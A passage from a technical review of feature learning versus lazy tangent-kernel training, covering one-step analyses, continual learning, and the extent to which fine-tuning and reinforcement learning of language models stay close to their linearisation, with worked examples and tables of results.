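Feature learning uses the training labels to decide which directions to amplify, so it can also amplify noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate the trade-off exactly for one large gradient step. Afterwards they discard the network's output layer and fit ridge regression to the features of layer ℓ. In a very wide network, the step changes the kernel matrix K of these features to

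K + c·Kyyᵀ K

where y is the list of labels. The factor c grows with the square of the step size and with ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which is 1 for the first layer and 385 for the tenth.

The predictions from the learned features are those of ridge regression on the original kernel, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. Suppose the labels lie almost entirely along a direction with eigenvalue 9, and the ridge penalty is 1. Ridge regression on the original kernel fits 90% of that component. As the step size grows, the multiplier approaches 10/9, and the fit approaches 100%. A noise component along a direction with eigenvalue 1/9 grows by the same factor, from 10% to 11%. Learned features therefore reduce the error due to ridge shrinkage and raise the error due to noise. Without a ridge penalty there is no shrinkage, and the multiplier is exactly 1.

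To find out when feature learning helps, Bhandarkar and Hanin use inputs with extra variance S along one direction and a linear target. If S = 0, or if the target has no component along that direction, the learned features can't beat ordinary ridge regression with the best penalty, whatever the step size. Otherwise, they provably do better if the squared target component divided by the noise variance falls in a certain range. With five input dimensions per example and S = 10, the range is 0.13 to 0.48. As S grows, the lower limit falls to 0.06 and the upper limit disappears. They also find settings where the learned features do worse than the original ones. These results cover a single training step, and further training could move the boundaries.

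The CIFAR-100 result suggests that non-linear networks can also overfit through the features they learn. Graldi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Petrini and colleagues, in which rich training made fully connected networks rely on overly sparse features and generalise worse.

#### Continual learning

In continual learning, a network trains on one task after another, and the usual problem is that it forgets the earlier ones. Graldi and colleagues trained ResNets on Split-CIFAR10, which divides the CIFAR-10 classes among successive tasks. They measured forgetting as the average relative drop in accuracy on a task after training on the later ones. Forgetting stayed low for small γ and rose sharply above about 0.1. The final average error was lowest near γ = 0.1, at every width. (On their scale, γ = 1 matches ordinary tangent kernel scaling at width 64.)

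This can happen in a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Task 1 has the single example (1, 0) and task 2 has the single example (0, 1), both with label 1. The two inputs are orthogonal.

- **Rich start**, with small, balanced weights. After task 1, a = w₁ = 1. Task 2 leaves w₁ alone but raises a to 1.27, so the output on task 1 rises from 1 to 1.27.
- **Lazy start**, with a = 10 and w₁ = w₂ = 0. Task 2 raises a by about 0.005%, and the output on task 1 stays at 1.

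Both tasks use the output weight a. The lazy network can fit the second task without noticeably moving it, and the rich one can't.

These experiments also help explain why researchers had disagreed about whether wider networks forget less. Forgetting decreased with width under ordinary tangent kernel scaling, because wider networks are lazier, but width made no difference under µP, which keeps the amount of feature learning constant across widths.

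The best γ also depended on how similar the tasks were, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. Its abstract says that strong feature learning helps only when tasks are highly similar, while its list of findings says that less similar tasks have a larger optimal γ.

### Which tasks gain

Two of these results seem to contradict each other. In the theory of multi-index targets, networks have the largest advantage over kernels when the inputs vary equally in all directions, but in Bhandarkar and Hanin's analysis the advantage disappears in that case.

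Feature learning helps when learning one part of a task reduces the number of examples needed to learn another. For a linear target, finding the relevant direction is the whole problem, and lazy and rich training both need on the order of d examples. For a non-linear target, a network that learns features can find the direction from the part of the target that needs few examples, then use it to fit the higher-degree parts, which would otherwise need many more.

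Sparse regression seems to be an exception, because its target is linear and its inputs vary equally in all directions. The gain there comes from the architecture. A diagonal network has separate weights for each input, so it can exploit the sparsity of the target. A fully connected linear network gains nothing from sparsity, because it reaches the ℓ2 solution even when its initial weights are tiny. Feature learning therefore needs a target with structure that the network can exploit.

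The benefit of feature learning depends as much on the amount of data as on the structure. A network needs roughly d examples to identify the relevant directions, and a fixed kernel needs around d_eff^ℓ examples to match the network on a target of degree ℓ. For a quadratic target with 1,000 equally varying inputs, feature learning is therefore most useful between a few thousand examples and about a million. Below that range, the learned features mostly reflect noise. If the inputs already vary most along the relevant directions, the range is much narrower or disappears, as seems to have happened on Fashion-MNIST.

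All of this assumes that the test data resemble the training data. Rich training concentrates a network on the features that predicted the training labels, which is a disadvantage if the task changes later or if some of those features were spurious. An intermediate level of richness can then work best, as it did on Split-CIFAR10. Tong and Pehlevan recommend tuning γ for each task, as one would the learning rate.

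## Whether fine-tuning of pretrained models is lazy

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on a new, usually smaller, dataset. It is lazy if the network stays close to its linearisation around the pretrained weights until training stops. Even if pretraining was rich, fine-tuning can be lazy or rich.

There is good reason to expect fine-tuning to be lazy if the network can already nearly solve the new task, because its outputs then start close to the labels, which makes κ small. Suppose pretraining left the model f = abx at a = b = 1, with output 1 at x = 1 and a tangent kernel of 2. If the new label is 1.1, κ is 0.05 and the kernel grows to 2.2 during training. Linearised training ends at a = b = 1.05, where the original model outputs 1.1025. If the new label is 4, κ is 1.5 and the kernel grows to 8. Linearised training then ends at a = b = 2.5, where the original model outputs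 6.25. Whether fine-tuning is lazy therefore depends on the new task as well as on the pretrained network.

The relevant kernel is now the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights θ_PT:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_PT) · ∇f(x′; θ_PT)

In lazy fine-tuning, the eigenvalues of the pretrained model's tangent kernel determine the order of learning. The same is true of the initial kernel in lazy training from scratch, but here pretraining has shaped the eigenvalues. Suppose pretraining leaves the model a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0.1. On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the kernel eigenvalues are 2 and 0.02, so linearised fine-tuning corrects errors on the first input 100 times faster. It quickly adjusts what the pretrained model already represents strongly and learns the rest slowly, however useful the rest would be for the new task.

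### Few-shot fine-tuning of a language model

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They say fine-tuning shows this behaviour if each step changes the outputs as the gradient predicts and the gradient stays close to its pretrained value.

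Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer for the task, while prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into filling in a blank. For a film review, the researchers append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Their theorem says that prompt-based fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in the limit of infinite width, provided that the pretrained model in that limit already solves the prompted task. Standard fine-tuning can't meet this condition because its new output layer is random. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a related result for attention networks of sufficient width, but doesn't establish whether a given model is wide enough.

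The experiments covered 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Here is the test accuracy of prompt-based fine-tuning and of regression with the pretrained kernel on six tasks, with 64 examples per class:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Pretrained kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| MR (sentiment) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| AG News (news topic) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
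| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| SNLI (the same question) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 showed kernel behaviour. Without a prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning reached 16 points on tasks where it was 3 points with one.

TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to unsuitable prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and in MNLI and SNLI the word "Maybe" between two sentences was ungrammatical. Prompts don't explain everything, because the pretrained model was already well above chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did badly, and near chance on QNLI and RTE, where the kernel did well.

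The criteria were also loose. The linearised model only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed on average by less than twice their original size, so a kernel whose entries all doubled would pass. The 8 tasks are therefore examples of roughly linear fine-tuning, and Malladi and colleagues recommend looking at the underlying measurements instead of the count.

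### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning can also be pushed towards laziness. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_PT‖² to the sum of squared errors, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Let R be the length of the residual vector at the start. Let L bound how fast the training outputs change with the weights, and let M bound how fast their gradients change. The loss pushes the weights away from θ_PT at a speed of at most 2LR, while the penalty pulls them back at λ times their distance. This gives

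‖θ(t) − θ_PT‖ ≤ 2LR · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without the penalty the bound would be 2LRt, which grows without limit. With it, the distance never exceeds 2LR/λ. The gap between the outputs of the penalised network and those of the linearised model then satisfies

‖f(t) − f_lin(t)‖ ≤ 2L²R · (4MR/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

The term 4MR/λ comes from the change in the kernel and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. The 1 comes from the penalty itself, because the linearised model in this comparison has no penalty. For example, with L = R = 1, M = 10 and t = 0.5, the bound is 10 without a penalty, 4.0 at λ = 10 and 1.4 at λ = 100, but no λ brings it below 1.

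The bound also keeps growing with time. Neither model's error ever exceeds R, so the gap can't exceed 2R in any case. With a strong penalty, the bound is therefore only informative until about t = 1/L², so the theorem guarantees closeness only early in training. By then, the linearised model has fitted at most 86% of the error along its fastest direction, and at most 2% along a direction with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller.

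The experiments used LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The model was again RoBERTa-base, trained with cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimiser, neither of which the theorem covers. The tasks were CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST-2.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: weight distance | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight distance | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
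|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed up to λ = 10. At λ = 50 it fell by 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2, and even then the gap to the linearised model shrank by only 28% and 39% respectively. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that their linearity analysis covers only penalised fine-tuning, so despite its title, the paper doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy.

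They also tried to predict how well fine-tuning would work from the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues before training. A wider spread tended to go with lower accuracy across datasets, but it was little help in predicting accuracy within a dataset. On IMDb film reviews, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest (after adding a small constant to both) ranged from 10 to 5,899 depending on which layers they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

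### A kernel that keeps moving in a narrow region

A network can also be outside the lazy regime even though its kernel changes little. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained standard image classifiers from scratch and measured the kernel distance, which is 1 minus the kernel alignment. The kernel changed rapidly for roughly the first 2,000 steps. After that, its distance from any reference point rose and then levelled off, so the kernel was still moving, but within a narrow region. Fort and colleagues had earlier hypothesised that this second phase was lazy.

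To test that hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues trained a network normally up to some step and then switched to linearised training until step 10,000. If the second phase were lazy, switching later within it would make little difference. Instead, test accuracy generally kept rising as the switch came later, especially after step 2,000, so the confined movement of the kernel was still improving the network.

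Linearising a partly trained network resembles lazy fine-tuning, but the task stayed the same in these experiments, so the evidence about new tasks is indirect. The two phases also don't always occur. Zhou and colleagues show a run in which the kernel kept evolving and no second phase appeared.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The strongest measurements in favour of laziness come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model generates solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted the fine-tuned weights of publicly released models into the linear expansion around the starting model. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the fine-tuned models using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical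 probability distributions.

| Starting model | Training | KL divergence from linearised version | Parameters left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised | 12.7 | 2.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement (maths) | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement (code) | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 17.9 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement (maths) | 0.042 | 79.9% |
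| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement (maths) | 0.052 | 79.3% |

A divergence of 0.06 means that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about a third. At 12.7 they differ by a factor of more than 300,000, so the linearisation is useless. The two rows for Qwen3-8B-Base give the most direct comparison because both start from the same model.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the tangent kernel of a 3-billion-parameter model on 256 examples, using only some of its layers. Reinforcement learning left the kernel's entries nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed them widely. The hidden representations also rotated less under reinforcement learning.

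These results are good evidence that the kernel was nearly fixed in the reinforcement learning runs, but it is less clear how much the runs changed the model. A linear expansion is easily accurate if the outputs barely moved, and the comparison doesn't include the divergence between each tuned model and its starting model.

Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model by very different amounts. Malladi and colleagues taught a model to classify sentences from a few dozen examples, whereas the supervised runs in the table trained models on large collections of reasoning problems, so the first can be roughly linear even if the second is not.

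#### Easy problems first

If fine-tuning is lazy, a model should improve first on what its pretrained kernel represents well. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a small controlled experiment. They pretrained a digit classifier on data in which some classes were up to 16 times more common than others, then continued with reinforcement learning on mostly rare classes. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the kernel aligned with the labels of the rare classes, and the longer the network took to learn those classes.

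A language model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved on easy problems but barely on hard ones, even when it trained only on the hard ones. This isn't clear evidence of a frozen kernel, because reinforcement learning can also slow progress on hard problems. The training compared 16 attempts at each problem, and if all 16 fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives a useful comparison in only about 15% of such groups.

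Longer training on hard problems, from 512 to 2,048 steps, did move the model away from its linearisation. It solved more of the problems that the starting model had never solved in 128 attempts, but forgot some easy ones. These were single runs.

#### A kernel for each step

A paper can use the tangent kernel without assuming that it stays fixed. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, recomputes it at the current weights, so the equation holds for any small step, lazy or not. The final layer of a language model multiplies a feature vector φ by a matrix W, which splits the kernel into two parts:

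K = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ · I + W · (∂φ(x)/∂θ)(∂φ(x′)/∂θ)ᵀ · Wᵀ

The part with the inner product comes from training W, and the rest from training the layers below. The feature vectors of different inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one language model and 0.66 in another. Because the features are so similar, rewarding a word in one context also raises its probability in unrelated contexts. Tomihari suggests that this explains why reinforcement learning makes models more confident and their outputs less varied.

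W also finished changing earlier than the other layers. This affects the second part of the kernel, which contains W, but it doesn't show how much the kernel changed overall, because the measurement scales each layer's movement by its own final value.

### Weight change, linear outputs and equal accuracy

Papers on fine-tuning often conflate three claims: that the weights moved little, that the linearised model predicts the fine-tuned model's outputs, and that it performs as well. For example, *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) argues that fine-tuning is in a linear regime because the weights change little.

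The results above contradict that inference. On SST-2, a penalty of 1 reduced the weight distance fivefold, yet the output gap grew from 2.79 to 3.22. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base left 69.5% of the parameters unchanged but had the largest divergence in the table. The reinforcement learning run on code changed over half of its parameters and stayed far closer to its linearised version. Zheng and Proutiere (2026) likewise warn in *Curvature-Guided LoRA* that small differences in parameters can cause large differences in function.

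Two fine-tuning methods can end at different outputs even when linearisation predicts each of them accurately. In the linearised setting with the squared loss, each method fits only the part of the residual that its trainable features can express. A 768 × 768 weight matrix has 589,824 trainable parameters under full fine-tuning and 12,288 under LoRA at rank 8. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA nearly preserves the kernel if its rank is large enough, because its random starting matrix approximately preserves inner products between gradients. At a smaller rank, both methods can be lazy and still give different predictions. Zheng and Proutiere therefore choose LoRA's starting matrices to bring its linearised outputs as close as possible to those of full fine-tuning.

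Equal accuracy is the weakest evidence of laziness, because very different training paths can classify the same examples correctly. On AG News, the pretrained kernel was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam did not follow its linearisation. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate they selected for the best accuracy, which was large enough to take the network out of the linear regime. In their view, a smaller one would probably have solved the task too.
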